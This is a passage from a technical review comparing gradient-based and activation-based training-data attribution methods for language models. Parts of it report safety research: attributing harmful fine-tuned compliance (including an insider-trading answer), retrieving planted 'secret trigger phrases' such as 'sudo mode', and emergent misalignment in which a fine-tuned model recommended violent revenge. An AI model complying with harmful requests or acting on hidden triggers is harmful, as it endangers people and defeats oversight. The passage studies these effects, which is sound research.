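Chang and colleagues checked whether the retrieved texts stated the fact. They also ran a tail-patch test, in which they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this increase over the ten highest-ranked texts for each query. BM25 was better at finding texts that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding texts that raised the answer's probability. When TrackStar's highly ranked texts did not state the fact, they often supported expectations about a type of relation, common entities or names. The texts that stated the fact and the texts that raised the answer's probability overlapped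 more as the model grew and as it trained on more data.

The tail-patch test measures how much one more training step on a text raises the probability of a fact. This favours gradient-based scores, because the dot product of two gradients approximates the same effect. Even so, the result shows that texts stating a fact are often not the ones that raise its probability most. It does not show which texts the model learned the fact from. Further training on a text may have little effect because the model has already learned from it.

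Scores also depend heavily on the number of candidate texts. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an earlier gradient-based method, with 300 distractors per query and obtained a mean reciprocal rank of 40.1 on the scale used above. When the method searched all 19.6 million sentences, the score fell to 0.1. The results Akyürek and colleagues obtained with their short candidate lists are therefore upper bounds, as they acknowledge.

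### Facts and grammar with a known source

A text can state a fact without being the place where the model learned it. Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with this problem by removing the suspected source before they tested any scores. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Divide the training corpus into texts that have a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and texts that lack it.
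2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on only the texts that lack the property.
3. Keep the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Count how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences for these queries have the property.

The GPT-2-type models were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers compared three gradient-based scores: one without a Hessian, one with the TrackStar approximation and one with K-FAC. They used each score to rank a sample of about five million sentences. A sentence's score was its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect version. This subtraction removes most of what the two versions have in common.

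| Property | Correct and incorrect test sentence | Best share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
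| Facts, mixed corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Same type | 26% |

K-FAC recovered the most examples of the grammatical constructions and TrackStar the most of the facts, while the score without a Hessian was consistently the weakest. BM25 retrieved the reflexive pronoun examples perfectly, presumably because subtracting the incorrect sentence leaves only the pronoun to search for. For facts, the subtraction leaves only the name of the answer, so BM25 could not distinguish a sentence about Paris and France from any other sentence about France. It did much better when given the whole correct sentence.

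Facts were hard to remove from the model. When trained on Wikipedia, it got about 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its corpus right. For the filtered model, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities of one of those 660 facts. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, unless that entity was very common. The filtered model still got about 400 of the 660 facts right and got 261 wrong. It also got roughly 160 facts right that the full model had got wrong, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to the disappearance of competing answers. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the data, "Prague" could become the top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

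For the 261 lost facts, the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest rarely stated the fact. About 66% mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Between 4% and 9% stated the same relation about something else, such as the capital of Germany, and 2% to 13% contained a relation phrase but no relevant entity.

Some of these sentences may still be relevant. The filter had removed many single-entity sentences, but only sentences with both entities counted as correct retrievals, so some of the 66% may belong to the data whose removal made the model lose the fact. A sentence about Paris that does not mention France could also help indirectly, by making "Paris" a more likely answer to questions about cities. The share of correct retrievals is therefore a lower bound on how often the scores found relevant data.

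The grammatical results show a similar mixture of direct and indirect evidence. For "the boy hurt himself", a high-ranking sentence might be one like "the boy hurt his knee", which lacks the reflexive but has a pronoun that agrees with the subject. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study in which Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences that lacked the construction in question from the training data. This reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences, so at least some indirect evidence of this kind affects the model.

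The same gradient-based score can match a grammatical category for some constructions and almost only the exact word for others. Among the retrieved sentences with a word that needs a negation, about 30% used a different one from the query, such as "at all" instead of "anymore". For reflexives and question word order, this figure was under 3% on average.

### Class labels

Activation-based scores have succeeded most clearly at finding examples of the query's own class. Li and colleagues (2024) compared RepSim with three gradient-based scores on models they had fine-tuned on small datasets. They counted a score as accurate if its top example belonged to the same class as the query. Coverage is the share of same-class examples in a longer list, which has as many examples as the class. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, with the best gradient-based result in each cell.

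| Task | Accuracy, gradient-based | Accuracy, RepSim | Coverage, gradient-based | Coverage, RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion expressed in a sentence (5 classes) | 33.2% | 88.5% | 27.5% | 48.0% |
| Type of sentence transformation (10 classes) | 39.0% | 100% | 24.4% | 98.3% |
| Type of arithmetic problem (10 classes) | 99.0% | 100% | 85.2% | 100% |
| Harmful examples (20 among 250) | 7.3% | 97.7% | 14.3% | 51.3% |
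| Secret trigger phrases (5 phrases) | 42.6% | 100% | 26.9% | 91.3% |

Choosing examples at random would give coverage of 20% for emotions, 10% for sentence transformations and 8% for harmful examples, so several of the gradient-based results are close to chance. The difference between gradient-based and activation-based measures was small only for arithmetic problems. Results for a second model, Mistral 7B, were similar, except that RepSim's coverage of the harmful examples was only 16.1%. RepSim nearly always ranked a harmful example first but missed most of the others.

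One query asked how to commit insider trading, and the fine-tuned model had complied. The gradient-based scores ranked harmless examples about recycling paper or linear regression highest. RepSim's top-ranked example explained how to steal someone's identity. It matches the query better in meaning, but also in form, because both requests begin with "Give step-by-step instructions" and both answers are numbered lists that share some phrases.

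The test assumes that examples of the query's class are the most influential. A similarity score can meet this standard by design when the model's activations separate the classes, even if the score contains no information about what the model learned from an example. If the model could already tell sad sentences from angry ones before fine-tuning, RepSim could score highly without any fine-tuning. RepSim may also benefit from using the last token's activations. If the text includes the answer, that token comes at or just after the class label, which is what the test compares.

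Independent evidence shows that harmful examples do matter as a group. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples led it to comply with about 90% of harmful requests, even when most of the data was harmless. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone did not have this effect, so a score that ranks an example about paper recycling first does not identify the cause of the behaviour. But with 20 similar examples in the data, removing any single one might change little.

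Other details of the set-up made the task difficult for gradient-based scores. Li and colleagues trained on the mixed datasets for up to 50 passes through the data, after which the errors on most examples may have been very small. Their formulas also do not normalise the gradients, which lets outliers rank highly. They argue that, if the Hessian has low rank, even a small damping constant can bring the damped inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix. They suggest that this is why their scores with and without a Hessian gave similar results. If so, the experiment mostly tests the plain dot product and provides less evidence about influence functions with an accurate Hessian.

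Deng and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in their test with sentence transformations. Almost all the examples ranked highest by their last-layer gradient score were of the right kind, far more than with the activation-based version of the same formula. That version summed similarities over pairs of tokens instead of taking the cosine of the last token's activations. Either family of measures can therefore have a success rate near 100% or do poorly in this kind of test.

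Li and colleagues also tested each score by fine-tuning a new model on the examples it ranked highest for the validation queries. On emotions and sentence transformations, RepSim's examples produced better models than those chosen by the gradient-based scores, while on arithmetic all the scores gave similar results. This shows that RepSim chose useful data, but it is weaker evidence that each example mattered for the query it was chosen for. If a score retrieves examples of the right class for queries from every class, its combined collection covers all the classes. If a score returns the same few outliers for many queries, its collection is narrow, and a model trained on it would do badly on the missing classes.

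### The choice of query

The examples a score retrieves also depend on what the user asks about, even if the training gradients stay the same. Kowal and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt about how to take revenge on someone. A Qwen2.5-7B model they had fine-tuned on misaligned political opinions recommended buying a weapon and attacking the person, and also mentioned identity verification, privacy concerns and freedom of speech laws.

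The researchers used a sparse autoencoder for a different model, Gemma 3, to summarise which kinds of training examples had the most influence. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active on any one text. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable topic. The researchers grouped the training examples by their active features and added up each group's influence.

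With the ordinary influence function, the leading features included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence replaces the loss on the answer with the activation along a concept vector for evil. Its leading features included slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and criminality. Almost all of the influence of these groups came from the misaligned half of the training data. Apparently, the influence function responded to the incidental legal and commercial vocabulary in the answer, and Concept Influence responded to evil as a trait.

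This is a single example, which Kowal and colleagues use to explain their method. They also report that the top feature's score under Concept Influence was nearly 2,000 times the top feature's score under the influence function. That ratio has no clear meaning, because the first score measures a change in an activation and the second a change in the loss, which have different units. For comparing the two families, it matters more that both scores use gradients of the training loss and an inverse Hessian. The example shows that a gradient-based score can retrieve thematically related data when the query is a concept, so using gradients did not make the mismatch in the first list unavoidable.

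### Form or meaning

Akyürek et al., Li et al., and Deng et al. compared gradients with activations from the same model. Kowal et al. did so in other experiments, but their comparison of features includes only gradient-based scores. Kim et al. studied only gradients. Sindlinger et al. compared several gradient-based scores with BM25. Chang et al. also included text embeddings, but these came from a separate model built for search, so they do not show how the language model represents its training data.

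The evidence that gradients match form is strong for answer formats, at least on average across datasets. But Li and colleagues found several cases where gradient-based scores failed to match form. The classes in their sentence-transformation task are purely formal, such as replacing every vowel with an asterisk or capitalising every word. The best gradient-based score ranked an example of the right class first for only 39% of queries to Llama 2 and 54% of queries to Mistral, while RepSim did so for every query. RepSim was also better at matching the secret triggers, which were fixed phrases such as "sudo mode". In the arithmetic task, each class is one question template with different numbers, and both families of measures matched the template almost perfectly.

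The tasks with emotions and harmful requests give some support to the claim that activations match texts by meaning, since texts in the same class have at least partly the same meaning. But the same score was even better at matching texts by capitalisation rule. In the fact-tracing test, activation similarity worked best at the layer that mainly encodes vocabulary. These results suggest that activation-based scores respond to whatever distinguishes texts at the chosen layer and token, which may be a topic, a word or an output format.

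The examples a gradient-based score ranks highest depend on which tokens contribute to the loss, how much error the model still makes on them, and whether the score suppresses directions that many examples share. Kim and colleagues computed the loss on answers that were often a single letter. Sindlinger and colleagues scored whole sentences, and Chang and colleagues used every token of a training text and reduced the weight of the query template. These differences likely explain why the scores retrieved different kinds of examples, although all of them compare gradients.

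Researchers could test the summary directly by computing activation similarities for the examples in Kim and colleagues' 35 datasets and checking whether the similarities follow the task or the format. The result may depend on which token the activations come from. Just before the answer to a multiple-choice question, the model has to prepare to write an option label, so activations at that position could follow the format as closely as the gradients do. Activations averaged over the whole question would probably contain more information about its subject.

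## How closely the two rankings agree

Gradient-based and activation-based scores can rank the same training examples for the same queries, so researchers can directly measure how well the two rankings agree. Three studies have done this, on text classifiers in 2021 and large language models in 2026. In all three, some scores formed groups that agreed well internally and poorly with the remaining scores, but these groups did not always separate gradient-based scores from activation-based ones.

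### BERT classifiers

In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model BERT on two classification tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it classifies a pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They used 6,920 training examples for SST-2 and 10,000 for MNLI, and the models reached accuracies of 90.6% and 71.2%.

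Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared eight scores. Three were activation-based and compared the activations just before the output layer by dot product, cosine or Euclidean distance. The other five were gradient-based: the influence function, the gradient dot product, the gradient cosine, representer values and the version of RelatIF that divides by √I(z, z). For the influence function, they used either the top five layers of BERT or only the last linear layer. Each query took about five minutes with the five-layer version on a graphics card from 2015, less than a hundredth of a second with the last-layer version, and less than a ten-thousandth of a second with activation similarity.

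Gradient-based and activation-based scores had only a modest rank correlation, averaged over 100 queries with 500 training examples ranked for each. The influence function agreed closely with the gradient dot product, and RelatIF with the gradient cosine, so the Hessian made little difference to the order. The two versions of the influence function also agreed closely.

The two rankings agree less than one might expect, given that the last layer's gradients contain the activations that the activation-based scores compare. The error signals, curvature and normalisation changed the order considerably.

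Pezeshkpour and colleagues then tested whether the top-ranked examples mattered to the model. For each of 50 queries, they removed the 50 or 500 highest-ranked training examples, retrained the model and measured the change in the probability of the class the original model had predicted. A larger fall means the removed examples did more to support the prediction. All gradient-based scores in this test used the last layer.

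| Score | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Activation distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Activation cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Activation dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
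| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |
| RelatIF | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Representer values | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |

On SST-2, removing 500 examples lowered the probability by about half for almost every score used to choose them, and the two families did equally well. On MNLI, removing examples lowered it by 0.446 with the best gradient-based score and by 0.306 with the best activation-based score.

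When 50 examples were removed from MNLI, however, all three activation-based scores did better than all five gradient-based ones. The gradient dot product, which had the largest effect when 500 examples were removed, did no better than random choice here. The results for random choice had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so many of the differences in the 50-example columns are too small to interpret.

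### Normalised and unnormalised scores

Two further tests in the same study divide the scores differently. One concerns a known shortcut in tasks like MNLI. Models tend to judge that one sentence follows from another if they share most of their words, so they can be wrong about a pair such as "The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge". Pezeshkpour and colleagues took test pairs on which BERT had made this mistake and measured the word overlap within each top-ranked training pair. If BERT learned the shortcut from training pairs with high overlap, a good score should rank those pairs highly.

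In the other test, the researchers used each training example as a query and counted how often each score ranked that same example first, since every example is most similar to itself.

| Score | Query itself ranked first, SST-2 | Query itself ranked first, MNLI | Word overlap in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Activation cosine | 100% | 100% | 0.56 |
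| Gradient cosine | 95.9% | 92.5% | 0.56 |
| RelatIF | 95.8% | 92.5% | 0.56 |
| Activation dot product | 0.73% | 1.3% | 0.44 |
| Influence function | 0.01% | 0% | 0.44 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01% | 0% | 0.44 |
| Representer values | 0.01% | 0% | 0.35 |

Random training pairs had an overlap of 0.40. The treatment of vector length separates the upper half of the table from the lower half. Only the four scores in the lower half let examples with long vectors rank highly for almost any query. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that activation-based scores tend to find pairs with more overlap than gradient-based scores do, but cosine did as well with gradients as with activations, and the dot product did badly with both.

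The results also held when the query was a copy with one random token deleted. The activation cosine still ranked the SST-2 original first in 67.3% of cases, and the gradient cosine did so in 65.3%. Comparing an unnormalised gradient-based score with a cosine of activations therefore measures the effect of normalisation as well as that of using gradients. Many published comparisons are of this kind, including the one in which RepSim far outperformed influence functions at finding examples of the query's class.

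### A concept or an answer

Kowal and colleagues compared rankings in a study of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on datasets of political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half of the responses in each dataset were misaligned. One mathematics problem asks how many clips someone sold in total after selling 48 in April and half as many in May. The misaligned response doubles April's number instead of halving it, and gives a total of 144 instead of 72.

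They then ranked each dataset's examples by their contribution to the trait "evil", using the influence function, Concept Influence, the projection difference and the vector filter. For the first two, they had the fine-tuned model answer test questions, had another language model rate the answers, and averaged the gradients for the answers rated most evil. Both methods used EK-FAC and the parameters of the self-attention layers. The other two used only the model from before fine-tuning.

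The correlation between the influence function and Concept Influence was between 0.37 and 0.45, except on the medical data. The three scores that use a concept vector nearly always agreed more with each other than the two activation-based scores did with the influence function. Concept Influence is one of those three, although it needs gradients and a Hessian, like the influence function.

The design has two dimensions, the query and the method of computation, and the four scores cover only three of the four combinations:

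| Query | Gradients and a Hessian | Activations only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | Influence function | Not tested |
| A concept vector | Concept Influence | Projection difference, vector filter |

The influence function and Concept Influence differ only in the query, so their correlation of about 0.4 measures how much the ranking changes when the concept replaces the answer. This is a larger change than Kowal and colleagues found when they computed their influence scores from only every fifth or sixth layer. Those scores usually correlated above 0.9 with the scores from all layers, and at 0.6 to 0.7 in the worst cases.

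The influence function and the vector filter differ in their query, their computation and their model, since the influence function uses the fine-tuned model and the vector filter uses the one before fine-tuning. The low correlation between their scores therefore cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from using activations instead of gradients. It would help to test the missing combination, which is activations with the influence function's query. One such score is the cosine between the activations of each training response and those of the same evil answers. If it agreed with the influence function better than Concept Influence does, the query would matter more than the gradients.

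Kowal and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that "the two families of methods are measuring fundamentally different notions of influence". They say Hessian-based scores capture how an example would change the parameters and hence the predictions, while the faster scores measure how well an example's activations align with the concept vector. This describes the formulas accurately, but the correlations do not support the interpretation well, because Concept Influence uses a Hessian and still agrees with the faster scores. Their summary on the website of FAR.AI, a research organisation, counts Concept Influence as a gradient-based method, whereas their discussion of the correlations groups it with the vector-based ones. The data fit a narrower conclusion, that scoring examples against a trait ranks them differently from scoring them against particular answers.

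The composition of the datasets complicates the comparison further. Suppose two scores both rank every misaligned example above every benign one and agree on nothing else. Their rank correlation is then 0.75, simply because each half of the data is in the right place. Some of the agreement among the vector-based scores may be of this kind, with each score recognising the misaligned half but choosing different examples within it. Rank correlations computed within the misaligned half alone would show whether the scores agree on which bad examples matter most. (Two scores that separate the halves perfectly cannot have a rank correlation below 0.5, even if they order the examples within each half in opposite ways. A value of 0.4 would therefore mean that at least one of them mixes the halves.)

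### Twelve methods and three measures of agreement

The broadest comparison is by Schoenegger and Roth, who published it in November 2026. Their twelve methods fall into four groups:

- four that use gradients: the raw gradient, the normalised gradient, a version adjusted for Adam and one with an inverse Hessian
- three that use the model's internal states: RepSim, mean pooling and the attention patterns
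- two that use text embeddings from separate models
- three that count shared words, including BM25

The researchers fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, which gave 35 fine-tuned models. The datasets covered general instructions, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each model, the researchers compared the methods on 1,000 random documents. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them, so they computed gradients only for these added parameters.

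Agreement between two methods can mean several things, and Schoenegger and Roth measure three of them. Representational alignment compares the vectors that the methods assign to documents, before anyone computes a ranking. Let R_i be the matrix that has method i's vector for each document as a row. The matrix K_i = R_i R_iᵀ then lists the similarity of every pair of documents according to that method. Their main measure, called centered kernel alignment (CKA), is the cosine between two such matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

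$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j)=\frac{\langle K_i,K_j\rangle}{\lVert K_i\rVert\,\lVert K_j\rVert}$$

The score is close to 1 if the two methods produce similar vectors for the same pairs of documents, even when one method's vectors differ from the other's in length and meaning.

Functional alignment is the rank correlation between the two methods' scores for each query, averaged over queries. Schoenegger and Roth report Kendall's τ as well as the usual Spearman correlation. Kendall's τ is the share of document pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. For example, the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B have two of their three pairs in the same order, so τ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

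Cross-method predictability measures how well method i's scores predict which of two documents method j ranks higher. For each query, the researchers drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a logistic regression on 80% of them, with the difference between the two documents' scores under method i as its only input. Predictability is the regression's accuracy on the remaining pairs, where guessing would give 0.5.

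Methods within a group generally had similar representations and predicted each other's decisions well. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for pairs within a group, though one such pair, the Adam-adjusted gradients and the Hessian-based score, reached only 0.56 on the general instruction data. Across groups, accuracy exceeded 0.65 only for pairs of a word-overlap method and an embedding model, and never for a gradient-based score and an activation-based score from the same model.

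The rank correlations were lower and less regular. Only the two embedding models stood out clearly as a group, and the correlation between gradients and embeddings was negligible. BM25 and the attention-based method had fairly similar representations but weak rank correlations and low predictability. Document length may explain this, since both methods tend to assign larger vectors to longer texts, but the paper does not test that explanation.

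Schoenegger and Roth found considerably lower rank correlations than the 2021 study of BERT. The difference in tasks may be one reason. In a classifier, gradients and activations both depend strongly on a few class labels, which makes their rankings more similar than they would be for free text. The 2021 study also relied largely on last-layer gradients, which contain the compared activations as a factor, whereas Schoenegger and Roth's LoRA gradients come from matrices throughout the network.

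The groups were stable across models and datasets. For each combination, Schoenegger and Roth arranged the methods in a tree, with methods that agree more closely on nearby branches. Correlations between trees from different combinations averaged 0.71 to 0.80, depending on the measure. But trees based on CKA had almost no correlation (0.05) with trees based on rank correlation, so two methods can encode documents in similar ways and still order them differently for a query.

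### What pairwise predictability adds

Earlier studies had found that methods from different families rank examples differently but do about equally well in practical tests. To explain this, Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods may agree on which of two documents matters more, even though they disagree on the ranking of the whole dataset.

However, a ranking consists of nothing but decisions about pairs. If two rankings agree on 75% of all pairs, then τ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the random pairs in the test come from the whole dataset. The logistic regression can add very little, because it learns a single number w:

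$$P(\text{method } j \text{ ranks } a \text{ above } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w x}}$$

Here x is the standardised difference between the two documents' scores under method i. The mean of x before standardisation is close to zero for random pairs, so standardising hardly affects its sign. If w is positive, the regression predicts that method j orders every pair as method i does, and if w is negative, it predicts the opposite order for every pair. The size of w changes the stated probabilities but not the predictions. Apart from sampling error, the best accuracy it can reach for a query is therefore

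$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

Cross-method predictability is mainly the absolute value of a rank correlation. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to an average |τ| of 0.5, 0.65 to 0.3, and 0.56 to 0.12.

Predictability can be high even when the average rank correlation is close to zero, because the sign of w can differ between queries. Suppose τ is 0.6 for one query and −0.6 for another. The average is zero, but the regression fits a positive w for the first query and a negative w for the second, and predicts 80% of the pairs correctly for each query.

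Schoenegger and Roth report negligible rank correlation but high predictability between the gradient dot products and the Hessian-based score. They infer that the Hessian changes the scores while preserving information about which document in a pair is more relevant. But if that information is preserved, the two rankings must be related for most queries, in the same order for some and in reverse order for others.

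A difference in sign conventions may contribute to the near-zero average correlation but cannot explain it alone. The paper's formula for the Hessian-based score begins with a minus sign, and its gradient dot products have none, so two methods that agreed perfectly would have a rank correlation of −1. That would make the correlation strongly negative for every query, so the average would not be near zero. Reporting the average of |τ| next to the average of τ would show how often the sign changes.

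Changes of sign also make predictability less useful in practice. Someone who uses a low-compute score in place of a high-compute one has to know whether to read the low-compute ranking from the top or from the bottom. The regression learns this for each query from 1,600 pairs that the high-compute method has already ordered, and the user would not have those ordered pairs.

The proposed explanation leaves most of the similar performance of gradient-based and activation-based scores unexplained, because the two agree too weakly. Their predictability was at most 0.65, so their average |τ| was at most about 0.3. Schoenegger and Roth did not run practical tests, and they recommend that future work check whether predictability forecasts performance in such tests.

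### Shared neighbours

Schoenegger and Roth also examined short lists by hand, using raw gradients, RepSim, BM25 and one of the embedding models. For each pair of methods and each dataset, they selected the document whose five nearest neighbours overlapped most and the one whose neighbours overlapped least, which gave 60 cases. The table shows the largest overlaps for three of the pairs.

| Dataset | Gradients and RepSim | Gradients and BM25 | RepSim and BM25 |
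|---|---|---|---|
| Fact tracing | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mathematics | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Programming | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Reading comprehension | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| General instructions | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

These overlaps are best cases rather than typical ones. If the search covered all 1,000 documents, two unrelated methods would share at least one neighbour for about 25 of them, so a best case of one shared neighbour in five is no better than chance. The overlaps between gradients and RepSim are mostly too large to be chance, so the two methods sometimes find the same examples even though their rankings agree poorly overall. In four of the five datasets, though, RepSim's largest overlap with BM25 was at least as large as its largest overlap with gradients.

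In the general instruction data, the document whose neighbours overlapped most between the gradient method and RepSim was a refusal. All its neighbours under both methods were refusals with nearly the same wording. In the reading comprehension data, the document with the most overlap had gradient neighbours whose answers were all numbers or dates, while its RepSim neighbours included one whose answer was a place name.

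Even when the two lists overlap least, they can contain the same kind of example. For one reading comprehension question that the given text does not answer, the gradient method and RepSim selected largely different neighbours, but every example in both lists was also a question that its text did not answer. In the fact-tracing data, all but one of the examples in the two least similar lists belonged to the same semantic category as the query. In the mathematics data, however, the gradient method's neighbours broke the problem into smaller ones, as the query did, while RepSim's did not.

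Schoenegger and Roth conclude that gradients and embeddings group examples by shared patterns of instruction and response, whereas BM25 often matches repeated prompt templates. They judged a few extreme cases by eye, so their conclusion is more a hypothesis than a measurement.

### How different rankings can have similar effects

The reading comprehension case suggests one reason why removing examples chosen by different scores can change a model by the same amount. If a dataset contains 1,000 interchangeable refusals, two scores could each select 500 with no overlap. Removing either set would leave 500 refusals, so the two retrained models would behave alike.

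Rank correlation also gives little weight to the top of the ranking, which is the part a removal test uses. If two rankings of 10,000 examples have the same top 500 but are otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation is only about 0.14, although removing the top 500 is the same experiment for both. If two rankings are identical except that the first 500 examples are swapped with the next 500, the correlation is 0.998, but the two tests remove entirely different examples. Schoenegger and Roth also computed rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. It showed the same weak agreement across groups, so a shared top is unlikely to fully explain the low rank correlations for language models.

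For a classifier with two classes, such as the SST-2 model, the factorisation implies that, ignoring the last layer's bias, the gradient cosine ranks examples with the query's label in the same order as the activation cosine and the others in reverse order. If half the examples have each label and the activation cosine ranks all those with the query's label first, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.75 but an identical top half. If activation similarity is unrelated to the label, the correlation falls to about zero. The two scores can therefore correlate only modestly while ranking largely the same examples at the top, which are the ones a removal test deletes.

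The tests are also coarse. Two scores can have the same average over 50 queries even if they succeed on different ones, and the effect of removing a block of 500 examples does not depend on their order within the block. Equal results show that both scores found useful examples, but not that they would agree on which single document to delete.

### Agreement and accuracy

If two scores have a low correlation, they cannot both be perfect measures of the same thing, but the correlation does not show which is better. If one score has a correlation of 0.5 with the true counterfactual effects, and a second score has a correlation of 0.4 with the first, the second score's correlation with the true effects can be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.99. Two equally accurate scores, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, could even be uncorrelated with each other because each captures a different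 part of the effect.

Two measures can agree closely and both be inaccurate. In the BERT study, the influence function and the gradient dot product ranked examples almost identically, but when the query was itself a training example, both almost always failed to rank it first. This happened because the same few examples with large gradients dominated both rankings.

Comparing rankings can show whether a fast score can replace a slow one, or whether using a Hessian changes the order enough to justify the extra computation. Deciding which score is right requires a measurement independent of the scores, such as retraining or the further training that Wei and colleagues use as their standard.

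## Predicting retraining, and scores that combine activations with gradients

The linear datamodeling score measures how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining on different subsets of the data. Untrained activation similarity does poorly on it for fine-tuned language models, and several newer methods are designed to improve on activation similarity with less computation than influence functions need.

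### The linear datamodeling score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of about the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on the query.
3. Score every training example for the query, and add up the scores of the examples in each subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these sums and the negative losses, since a subset with a higher sum should lead to a lower loss.
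5. Do the same for every query and average the correlations.

Suppose four training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2 for a query. The subsets AB, AC, BD and CD then have summed scores of 4, 3, −1 and −2. If training on each subset gives losses of 1.2, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.0 respectively, the scores rank only AB and AC in the wrong order, and the rank correlation is 0.8.

This tests predictions about random groups, so it does not show whether the top-ranked example is the right one. A score can also do fairly well without linking examples to the query, for instance by giving high values to training examples that lower the loss on every query.

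Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 subsets of each of four instruction datasets. The table shows their correlations multiplied by 100. LoGra is an influence function that uses compressed, normalised gradients and a K-FAC Hessian.

| Score | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activations | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| General text embedding | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 26.8 | 7.7 |
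| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 2.5 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 24.9 | 10.0 |
| TracIn | 14.8 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| LESS | 16.4 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 16.2 |
| LoGra | 19.8 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 26.8 | 18.5 |
| AirRep | 21.1 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 46.1 | 26.2 |

On the first three datasets, activations and the general embedding predicted almost nothing, and even counting shared words worked better. The embedding matched LoGra only on SafeRLHF, which mixes safe and unsafe answers. This may be because the share of unsafe answers in a subset affected the losses, and an embedding can recognise such answers without information about the model. The activations came only from the last layer, so activations from another layer might have worked better.

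### AirRep: vectors trained on retraining outcomes

Sun and colleagues' method, AirRep, also compares vectors, but it learns them from the results of retraining. The vectors come from a text encoder with 30 million parameters, which starts out as the general embedding model in the table. To train the encoder, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B separately on each of 10,000 random sets of 1,000 examples and recorded each model's losses on held-out texts.

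The encoder then learns from pairs of sets. For a text x, let r₁ and r₂ be the negative losses after training on the two sets, rescaled so that they are comparable between texts, and let f₁ and f₂ be AirRep's scores for the sets. If r₁ is higher, the encoder's training loss is

$$-w\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_1-f_2)}}$$

which is small when f₁ is well above f₂. The weight w grows with the gap between r₁ and r₂ up to a limit. It is zero for gaps below 0.1, where noise could easily have decided the order.

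AirRep also replaces the plain sum over a set with a weighted one. If e denotes the encoder's vector, the score of set S for text x is

$$f(x,S)=\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,(e_x\cdot e_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp|e_x\cdot e_i|}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp|e_x\cdot e_j|}$$

Suppose the examples in one set have dot products of 3, 0 and 0 with the query, and those in another have 1, 1 and 1. Both sets average 1, but AirRep scores the first 2.7 and the second 1. A few highly relevant examples therefore raise the score more than many slightly relevant ones, and an example's contribution depends on the rest of its set.

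Sun and colleagues motivate these weights with a second-order influence function for groups, which also weights examples unequally. The analogy is loose because the weights in that function depend on how well an example's gradient aligns with the rest of the group, whereas AirRep's depend on the example's similarity to the query.

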